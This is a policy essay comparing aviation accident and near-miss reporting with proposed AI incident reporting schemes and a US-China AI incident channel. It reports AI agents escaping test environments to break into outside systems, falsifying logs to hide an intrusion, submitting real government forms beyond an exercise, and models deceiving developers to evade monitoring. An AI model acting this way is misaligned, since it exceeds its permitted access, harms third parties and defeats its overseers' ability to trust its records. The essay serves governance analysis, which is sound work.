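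Neil Campbell, a former Australian investigator, told Bloomberg that the event looked deliberate, since crews almost never turn the fuel switches off in flight. David Soucie, an aviation analyst for CNN, added that pilots who had moved them by mistake would have tried to restore the fuel, and that the data showed no such attempt. But this evidence is limited, because the data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet and covered only the first 3,000 feet of the fall. Tony Stanton of the consultancy Strategic Air thought that two mechanical failures could not easily explain the sequence, but that the data could not prove intent or identify who had acted.

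The cockpit voice recorder ran on a backup battery after the data recorder stopped, so its audio might answer both questions, but only the Chinese government is known to have it. The NTSB kept no copy, so it could not leak the audio, just as NASA could not leak reporters' names it had not kept. But this also left the NTSB with no way to check what China might eventually publish about the recording.

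### Does a state's guilt explain the failures?

One explanation is that states cooperate when they suspect a technical fault and stop when they may be to blame. The table gives the evidence for the four crashes.

| Crash | Who first held the recorders | What the holder had to fear | When outsiders read them | Final safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAL 007 | Soviet Union | Its air force had fired | After nine years | ICAO, 1993 |
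| MH17 | Separatists | Their side had fired | Within days | Netherlands, 2015 |
| PS752 | Iran | Its air defence had fired | After six months | Iran, 2021 |
| MU5735 | China | Unclear, but the airline is state-owned | Soon after the crash | None by May 2026 |

The explanation best fits Soviet conduct in 1983, when the government hid tapes that contained evidence against its official story of a spy flight. It fits the MH17 recorders badly, since the separatists surrendered them quickly although a missile from their territory had destroyed the aircraft. But those recorders could show only that something had exploded outside the cockpit, not who had fired, so handing them over carried little risk. Radar data could have revealed more, and Russia did not provide them when the investigators asked. A more accurate explanation seems to be that a party shares evidence it expects to be harmless and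 withholds evidence it expects to hurt it.

After PS752 was shot down, Iran disclosed evidence against itself, but in the order that suited it. It admitted the shooting once others could prove it, and let foreigners hear the recordings after the admission had made them less damaging. It withheld the evidence about its commanders, which nobody outside Iran could obtain.

The explanation fits MU5735 less well, because the published evidence points to someone in the cockpit and no government has been accused of causing the crash. A finding of pilot suicide would embarrass a state-owned airline and the regulator that licensed its crew, but it would be much less damaging than a finding that a state shot the plane down. China also cooperated on the technical work and then failed to publish a conclusion, so these should be treated as separate decisions. A government needs foreign expertise to read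 a damaged recorder, but it can publish a conclusion on its own if it is willing.

Failure to publish a report is not good evidence of guilt. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) cites airline industry data on 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023, of which only 57 per cent led to a published final report. That leaves about 116 without one, far too many to blame on governments hiding their own misconduct, although some of the later inquiries may have been unfinished. According to the paper, parallel criminal proceedings are the most common source of delay, and some investigators lack money or expertise. Cases involving national security are also over-represented among the investigations that never end in a full public report. The amendment to Annex 13 due in 2028 makes it clearer that a state must complete and publish the investigations it starts, even while prosecutors are at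 work, but it adds no sanctions, so a government in China's position could still publish nothing.

Russia's behaviour in 1992 and 1993 contradicts the explanation most directly. The Soviet armed forces were plainly at fault, but Russia gave ICAO the evidence, paid part of its costs and opened the defence ministry to its investigators. However, the people in power had changed. Yeltsin could release the documents without admitting any fault of his own, and they damaged his rival Mikhail Gorbachev. He was also improving relations with South Korea, which he visited in autumn 1992. The explanation therefore holds up better if it applies to the government in office rather than the state. If that is right, it is worth preventing officials from destroying evidence even when they refuse to share it, since their successors may have different interests.

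Ukraine's decision in 2014 is a milder exception. It delegated the inquiry to the Dutch, although they were likely to examine Ukraine's failure to close its airspace, and they did criticise Ukraine for it. Ukraine probably expected the inquiry to harm Russia far more, and an independent finding would carry more weight than its own.

These crashes provide little evidence for the other half of the explanation, that states cooperate over technical faults, because none of them appears to have had a technical cause. The A320 directives of 2025 support it better, since the makers and regulators had nothing to gain by delay. But while Iran was still blaming a technical fault for the loss of PS752, the head of its civil aviation authority said Iran would not give the recorders to Boeing or the Americans. Some Iranian officers already knew the plane had been shot down, so the statement doesn't show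 how Iran would have treated a real engine failure, but suspicion of the United States alone may have been enough to make it refuse.

### The US and Chinese reviews of close encounters

American and Chinese military aircraft often fly close to each other over the seas near China. Officers from the two states regularly meet to discuss dangerous encounters, even though either state or both may be at fault.

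The meetings take place under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. In 2026 a working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May, and the two militaries held a second working group meeting and their annual meeting together in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In Shanghai they reviewed a year's compliance with their agreed rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters and chose topics for 2027. Another group on crisis prevention met in Washington earlier in November.

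The officers have advantages over crash investigators. Nobody has died in the encounters they usually discuss, so no families are waiting for an answer and no court is considering compensation. They don't have to agree on a cause or publish a report. Each side also expects the other's mistakes to endanger its own pilots, so both have a reason to keep the rules working.

Outsiders learn almost nothing from these meetings. The Chinese account of the Shanghai meeting mentioned no specific encounter and reported no findings, so outsiders can't tell whether either side admitted an error or changed its pilots' instructions. No neutral body compares the two sides' data the way ICAO compared the tapes in 1993. The meetings may reduce the danger, but there is no public evidence that they do.

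They are also easy to stop. China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024.

The two states find an actual collision much harder to discuss than a near miss, which they could raise at their next meeting. In April 2001, three years into the agreement, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Each government blamed the other side's pilot, and the two have never published a joint account of the accident.

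## Which AI reporting schemes copy aviation, and what do they lack?

AI developers usually learn about their systems' failures from their own logs, and the public learns about them when a developer or a victim speaks up. In 2023 Kris Shrishak proposed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that developers also report near misses to a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system like aviation's. Existing lists of AI incidents relied on press reports, so they mostly covered harm that had already happened.

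The case for sharing reports of near misses is much the same as it was after TWA 514. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, may try to exceed its limits at one company and fail, and a similar agent may succeed at another. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He adds that the usual warnings about software flaws don't help much, since there is often nothing to patch when an agent misbehaves.

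Later proposals drew on more than NASA's system. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports on whatever the law did not cover, and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries. According to a summary in Paper Notes, regulators typically run compulsory systems that hold companies to account, while other agencies tend to run systems for learning. A single system may not be able to do both.

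Aviation offers a compulsory reporting scheme to copy as well as NASA's voluntary one. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legal duty to report incidents after the release of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. It grouped the development of these models with aviation, nuclear power and dual-use biological research as sectors that could endanger national security.

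### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own and that it had been testing their hacking abilities internally. OpenAI later said that the intrusion took place on 11–13 July and that it realised on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible.

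OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. GovAI says the investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

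Other developers learned from the public announcement. According to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, they soon found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Before the end of July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. A confidential system could hardly have spread the warning faster. But the warning depended on Hugging Face noticing the intrusion, and even OpenAI might not have learned of a less noticeable one.

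### The schemes compared

| Scheme and status | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Confidentiality and legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, a draft open for comment in early September 2026 | Member organisations, to the alliance that runs it | Unauthorised access to another organisation's system, a breach of confidential information, continued probing after the operator suspects a problem, and some near misses | Four business days | Confidential reports, but no legal protection |
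| US key practices, voluntary guidance since 16 October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, to affected parties and then to federal agencies | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | No legal protection |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests, but no waiver of penalties |
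| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to a new state office called DIGIT | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | No waiver of penalties |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks, to the European AI Office | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay", and 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Officials must protect trade secrets, but no waiver of penalties |

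The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the only AI reporting scheme whose backers openly modelled it on NASA's aviation reporting system. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published it on 4 August 2026, a week after forming. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. Besides reporting confidentially, members would notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days.

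Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) wrongly presents NASA's reporting system as a way to analyse flight accidents, which the system excludes. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano compares the software that runs an agent, and can see everything it does, to a flight recorder. NASA's analysts work from people's accounts, while accident investigators use flight recorders. SAFE would combine the two approaches by asking members to preserve an agent's instructions, actions and credentials. ICAO tells states to protect cockpit recordings from the courts, but SAFE has no equivalent protection.

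The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the US practices. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A near miss is a control incident that was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructions, so an agent that obeys them has not caused a control incident.

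That definition depends more on the agent's conduct than on the damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. A harm-based rule might have missed this case, even though the model had left the exercise and dealt with a real government.

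### Which schemes would have required a report?

SAFE's draft clearly covers the Hugging Face intrusion, and would require a report even if the agents believed their environment was simulated. If OpenAI had been a member and the reporting period had started on 20 July, it would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 24 July and an update on repairs by 18 October. But Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. The US practices would also cover the intrusion if a company chose to follow them.

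California's law does not clearly cover it. Arnold and Llerena examined the law's definition, which New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

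OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, although deception is hard to define or prove. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophe requirement would be the hardest to meet, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries. They object that a company often cannot answer these questions before an investigation, so they are a poor test of whether to send a first report. Even when an incident qualifies, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

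New York's law had not taken effect, and its officials would have had to work with the same definition. OpenAI notified the EU, but the law may not have required it to, since the legal definition of a serious incident depends on harm. The voluntary code is clearer and calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The compulsory regime proposed in 2025 would also have missed the intrusion, because it covered only models in use after release.

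Deadlines would not have changed much for Hugging Face, since OpenAI went public the day after it recognised its agents' role. They matter more when nobody notices an incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists longer delays. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police on 18 July, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after another breach. A deadline that begins with discovery gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, and might even discourage it from looking.

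On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits that description. Monitoring would find more such events, but the state would still need to widen the reporting trigger to be told about them.

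### Why a company is not like a pilot

A pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a suspension and so keep his livelihood. An AI company has much less to gain from a similar waiver. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, which is a small sum for OpenAI. Lawsuits, lost customers and alarmed investors could cost it far more, and a regulator cannot waive those.

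NASA cannot shield pilots from lawsuits either, but it keeps no record of their names, and thousands of pilots could have written any given report. AI reports could be easier to trace because far fewer incidents are known. The Mitiga co-founder counted about 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed between July and October. He thought the true number was probably over 80, which is still fewer than the number of reports NASA receives in a day.

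If SAFE published an account of the Hugging Face intrusion without naming OpenAI, readers could still narrow down the company, because few companies have an unreleased model with advanced hacking abilities to test. If SAFE also left out the model's abilities and the purpose of the test, other developers would lose much of the lesson. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports. That would help with frequent, minor events, but an average of four companies' figures may not hide much about any one of them, especially from the other three.

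The closest counterpart to a pilot may be an engineer at one of these companies. Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on operational failures and the software around its models. Its test machines had access to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Anyone who noticed or caused the misunderstanding could have reported it confidentially before any model reached a real target. California's whistleblower law does more for an employee who accuses the company than for one who admits his own mistake. None of the five schemes gives that engineer anything like the FAA's waiver.

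### Nobody plays NASA's part

SAFE's reports would go to the alliance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance promises independent governance that no single vendor controls, but its members include companies that sell chips, cloud services or security products to AI developers, or compete with them. A developer that reports a failure would have to trust that its suppliers and rivals will not benefit from knowing about it, whereas NASA does not stand to gain from an airline's mistakes.

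Government agencies could join SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects in CircleID that this leaves out any public institution with NASA's standing. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, reviewable exceptions. Otherwise, he argues, developers outside the alliance will keep making mistakes that its members already understand.

OpenAI and Anthropic can already exchange warnings without SAFE. They and other leading developers have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But it was unclear in late 2025 how they were using the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether it helped any of them before July.

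NIST looks like a better candidate for NASA's role because it sets standards and does not regulate AI companies. The US practices ask organisations to send voluntary reports to both NIST and the NSA, an intelligence agency. According to Hoefer, the White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process. A company that fears the government's reaction may tell such an office little more than the law requires. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study AI-specific information sharing, so the division of work could still change.

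### Reports as evidence

SAFE has no safe harbour, meaning a legal guarantee that a company's disclosure will not count against it. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, the draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The newsletter adds that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that members preserve for SAFE, so a company that follows the draft carefully would be collecting evidence that could be used against it.

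The alliance is relying on companies' habit of sharing information about cyberattacks to overcome this fear, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, because the people most likely to object may work for companies that haven't joined. Also, a company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim, while one that reports a rogue agent may have caused the harm.

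Airline reporting programmes are more encouraging, since they survived rulings that gave plaintiffs access to pilots' reports. But the FAA's leniency gave pilots a separate reason to file, and SAFE offers no comparable incentive. The US practices don't mention legal privilege, and National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under lawyers' direction where appropriate. This makes sense for a company facing a lawsuit, but other developers could end up with a report that lawyers wrote to concede as little as possible.

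Justin Philip Flores raised another difference in a comment on Accascina's essay. Air traffic controllers can see many errors on radar, so a pilot who stays silent risks discovery, but outsiders rarely see what an agent does inside a developer's test. Flores asked what leverage a voluntary scheme would have, and doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of failures. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That is a fair defence of SAFE as a start, but it doesn't answer the question about leverage.

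### The case for compulsory reports and outside investigators

GovAI thinks the existing rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that outsiders investigate them or that other developers learn from them. Its seven recommendations resemble aviation's accident rules as much as NASA's system:

- Companies should have to report near misses.
- The rules should cover training, evaluation and internal use.
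- Independent investigators should examine serious incidents and near misses.
- Investigators should be able to trace an agent to its operator more reliably.
- The rules should specify which data developers must preserve.
- Governments should test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports.
- Developers should have to plan repairs, and someone should check that they make them and that the industry hears the lessons.

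The Hugging Face case most strongly supports the recommendations on investigation and evidence. OpenAI announced its role quickly, without waiting for a compulsory deadline, but outsiders depended on what it chose to disclose. The NTSB can investigate an air crash in the United States without the airline's permission. An AI investigator with similar powers could ask when the company first saw signs of trouble, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how it decided to resume testing.

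Compulsory near-miss reports are harder to design. An agent may hit the limits of its test environment many times a day, and if every failed attempt to get past them counts, officials will receive more reports than they can read. If companies decide which attempts were serious, they can leave out the embarrassing ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring short reports for a wide range of incidents and detailed disclosures for fewer, with an agency able to adjust both thresholds. They would also let a company send a simple notice first, so that its engineers can deal with the incident before writing a fuller report.

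Matias and Zhang argue that this arrangement would still leave gaps. Developers cannot observe what happens to models whose files anyone can download and run, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to others in the supply chain, such as businesses that deploy agents. They warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods to prevent this. They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and recommend reducing the burden of filing reports.

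A safe harbour could also conflict with an independent investigation. If the same officials receive a company's candid report and then investigate the incident, the company has reason to write cautiously. American aviation separates the two jobs. NASA handles near misses in confidence, and the NTSB investigates accidents. AI rules could do the same by sending control near misses to a body without enforcement powers and serious incidents to investigators. California's officials would then need more than the brief report state law now requires, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) already advises the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

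## What would work for AI reports between rival states?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a way of telling each other about AI incidents. Each government described the agreement in one sentence at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use its term.

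The channel is part of a wider dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The dialogue is led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the two countries' trade talks. They held the first session that month, according to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Neither the US nor China defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel.

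In September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In November he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such warnings would cover an American agent that breaks into a Chinese computer. The proposal is harder to apply to a Chinese model that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country uses that model to attack an American hospital, the developer and the Chinese government may not know about it.

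### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and for keeping AI under human control.

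The most specific result was an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which Bessent described on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the two governments left this out of their written statements. Even if both keep the promise, it doesn't cover a company's AI agent that escapes from a test. It could make such an escape harder to explain. If the agent attacked the other state, the company's government would have to persuade that state that no human had decided on the attack, despite having promised that humans make those decisions.

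Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has said whether they did, and neither seems to have named a contact for the channel in Shenzhen or said what would trigger its use. Three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

### What governments know about their own companies

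A government can tell a rival only about the AI incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that each country would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

Both are some way from this, Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House accord with AI companies sets no reporting duty or deadline. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing reporting arrangements but is not a regulator. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, even though British developers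 released one notable model last year and American developers released 59.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it has divided oversight of AI among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and other bodies. Some of these lack technical skill, and many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal logs. Lee and Hedlin want China to combine authority with expertise, and the United States to make testing compulsory and require outside auditors to report.

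Warnings can be slow even between friendly countries. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a co-founder of Mitiga counted 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia. Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. Australia is an American ally, and its officials had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. A Chinese ministry that found the same traces in its own logs might have suspected one, and it could have waited up to 84 days for OpenAI's notice.

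### Shared exposure

Rival governments still exchange warnings about aircraft because their airlines fly the same types. American and Chinese laboratories build separate models, so a flaw in one model's training need not affect the other country's. But their AI agents act on the same internet, and their engineers can make the same mistakes. A Chinese company that hires outside testers could have the same kind of misunderstanding that put Anthropic's test machines online.

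Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that either the US or China could mistake an AI incident for intentional escalation. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, argues in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries can set up a notification system without first building strategic trust, as long as they acknowledge that both are vulnerable.

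So rivals have some shared exposure, though less than two airlines that fly the same aircraft. They also have more to lose by sharing reports. When European regulators warned the Americans about a faulty A320 computer, they gave away nothing that would help anyone build a better aircraft or damage an existing one. But a full account of how an agent escaped from a test would show a rival what the newest model can do and perhaps how to repeat the escape.

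### A receiver who cannot punish

Pilots report to NASA because NASA cannot suspend them. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If Beijing told him that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of an agent, it would be telling a department that helps decide which chips the laboratory can use. The FAA's failed programme of 1975 had the same defect, because pilots had to report to the agency that could suspend them.

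In an emergency, however, a powerless receiver is of little use. If an AI agent is interfering with a power grid, the caller needs to reach someone who can stop the other government from retaliating. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The two governments could therefore keep a line between senior officials for emergencies, and afterwards exchange lessons through technical staff who don't work on trade or sanctions. Triolo thinks these staff could come from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The safety institutions look like the better choice for exchanging lessons, because a regulator can punish the domestic companies that have to provide them.

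### Waivers and limits on use

The FAA could promise leniency because it controlled the penalty. Trump could promise not to sanction a Chinese laboratory over an accident that Beijing reports promptly, but he could not bind Congress, the courts or his successor. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Trump now had less room to deliver what he promised.

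Bessent also said in September that OpenAI's management, not its agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. An official who takes that view of an American company is unlikely to excuse a Chinese one. A waiver would also require someone to decide whether an intrusion was inadvertent. American judges have disagreed about what counts as inadvertent even when they could question the pilot, and a foreign government would have far less evidence.

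A narrower rule would ban only the use of the notice itself as evidence, like the rule that protects NASA's reporters. Either government could still impose sanctions for what it discovered independently. But nobody could check compliance. If American officials learned from a notice that a Chinese model was good at finding software flaws, they would find it hard to ignore that when writing the next export rule. The two sides already disagree about misuse. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and Beijing called the accusation groundless.

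A government that suspected another of abusing its reports could only stop sharing them, as under ICAO's code of conduct. That deters abuse only if the other government values the warnings it would lose.

The NTSB released its data on the China Eastern crash because American law required it, and China may reasonably ask whether a notice about a Chinese laboratory would also be released. The United States could classify the notices, which would protect them from release under freedom-of-information requests but would not prevent leaks.

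### Hiding one laboratory

Suppose 300,000 pilots could have sent a particular report to NASA, and each detail left in it, such as whether the aircraft was a jet or the flight was at night, rules out half of the remaining pilots. Five details would leave 9,375 pilots, ten would leave 293, and about eighteen would single out one.

If Washington warned Beijing about an intrusion that only four American companies had models capable of carrying out, two details about the incident could be enough to identify the company involved. Even if Washington removed every detail, the other three would have good reason to deny involvement publicly, and their denials would expose the fourth.

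China might not need to know which of the four companies it was. The FAA could hardly suspend 293 pilots to catch one, but China could bar all four companies from its market.

De-identification also cannot hide the country, because Beijing knows who sent the notice. Removing technical details is therefore more useful between two governments than removing names. Beijing needs to know which of its computers the agent entered and when, but not how large the model was, how the company trained it or which sequence of steps got it through the security controls. Some of those steps may appear in the victim's logs anyway.

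### Showing that an intrusion was an accident

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't making a deliberate attack. Independent evidence would help. In 1993, ICAO could rely on Russia's tapes of KAL 007 because its experts compared them with recordings Russia did not control.

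An intrusion also leaves two sets of records. The laboratory has logs of the agent's instructions and actions, and the victim has logs of what reached its computers. If the times and commands match, the victim knows that the sender is describing the right event. The victim still can't tell whether anyone ordered the intrusion, since a military unit would have accurate logs too. The laboratory's logs are useful only if the agent could not change them. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal what they did at Hugging Face by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

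The sender could be more persuasive by giving help that an attacker would not want to give, such as a list of every account the agent took over, every file it copied and every program it left behind. A state that wanted to spy on the victim would lose its access by handing over a complete list. But it could leave out one way in, so the victim would still have to search its own systems.

Notices also help the receiver judge intent only if companies are quick to report accidents. For example, a state might suffer 20 intrusions, of which 18 are accidents and two are attacks, and the attacker might disguise one attack with a false accident notice. If companies and governments report all 18 accidents, the victim receives 19 notices, one of them false, and knows that the intrusion without a notice was an attack. If they report only nine, the victim receives ten notices, one of them false, and one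 of the ten unreported intrusions is also an attack. Attacks are then equally common with and without a notice, so a notice doesn't help the victim judge intent.

### When a government would report

A government that considers only its own interest will report an incident if

R + E > C + H

R is the value of the extra warnings the reporting state will get in return. E is the reduction in the expected harm from escalation. C is the harm from what the notice reveals about the state's companies' capabilities, and H is the harm from any further hostile use of the notice, such as sanctions or propaganda.

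Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing gets into a Chinese port's booking system, and the company tells Washington the same day. If Washington says nothing, China has a 60 per cent chance of finding the intrusion itself. If it does, there is a 10 per cent chance that it treats the intrusion as an attack and retaliates, at a cost to the United States of $2 billion. Prompt notice ensures that China knows, but cuts the chance of retaliation to 2 per cent. All the figures in the table are invented.

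| Cost to the United States, in millions of dollars | Say nothing | Short notice of what happened to the port | Full technical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected retaliation | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Revealed capability (C) | 0 | 20 | 150 |
| Further hostile use (H) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Value of warnings in return (R) | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Total | 120 | 70 | 200 |

E is $80 million for either kind of notice. Washington would send the short notice, which would leave it $50 million better off than if it stayed silent, but not the full account, which would leave it $80 million worse off.

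The result depends heavily on whether China would find out anyway. If the chance of that fell below 35 per cent, silence would cost Washington less than $70 million, so it would do better to keep quiet. A government therefore has the least reason to report when it is confident that its agent left no traces, which is when the victim most needs a warning. The table also leaves out what the warning is worth to the port.

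If the agent had tried to leave the company's test environment and failed, China would have had nothing to discover and no reason to retaliate. On the same figures, sending a short notice would cost Washington $60 million and bring warnings worth $30 million in return. Washington would therefore keep the near miss to itself, even though NASA's system collects near misses.

China could try to change this by withholding its own warnings until Washington sent more, but it would not know when to retaliate because it cannot tell a laboratory with no near misses from one that hides them. Reciprocity works best for incidents the other side has some chance of detecting.

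### Four ways to design the exchange

The simplest design would require a notice only when an AI system affects the other country. The sender would describe which computers the system reached, what it changed or copied, and whether it had stopped, and would name someone to call. The notice would reveal little about the model, and the victim could check the account against its own logs.

It still matters which incidents trigger a report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach of a health data portal would meet Triolo's trigger but might not meet Chan's. Triolo's is better for preventing misunderstandings, because officials who find an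 intruder have to decide how to respond before they know how much harm it will do.

The broader trigger would probably not produce too many reports to handle either. Even the Mitiga co-founder's estimate of over 80 unauthorised actions averages less than one a day, and presumably few of those reached China.

The two countries could also exchange defensive lessons without model details. For example, if an agent found a route to the internet from a partner's test machines, an American laboratory could advise Chinese laboratories to check for such routes themselves, without describing the agent. In the A320 case, mechanics similarly needed a part number but not an account of the flight. Removing the model details lowers C, so the two sides could also share some lessons from near misses. The sender should fix its own weakness first, because a rival could use the lesson to find it.

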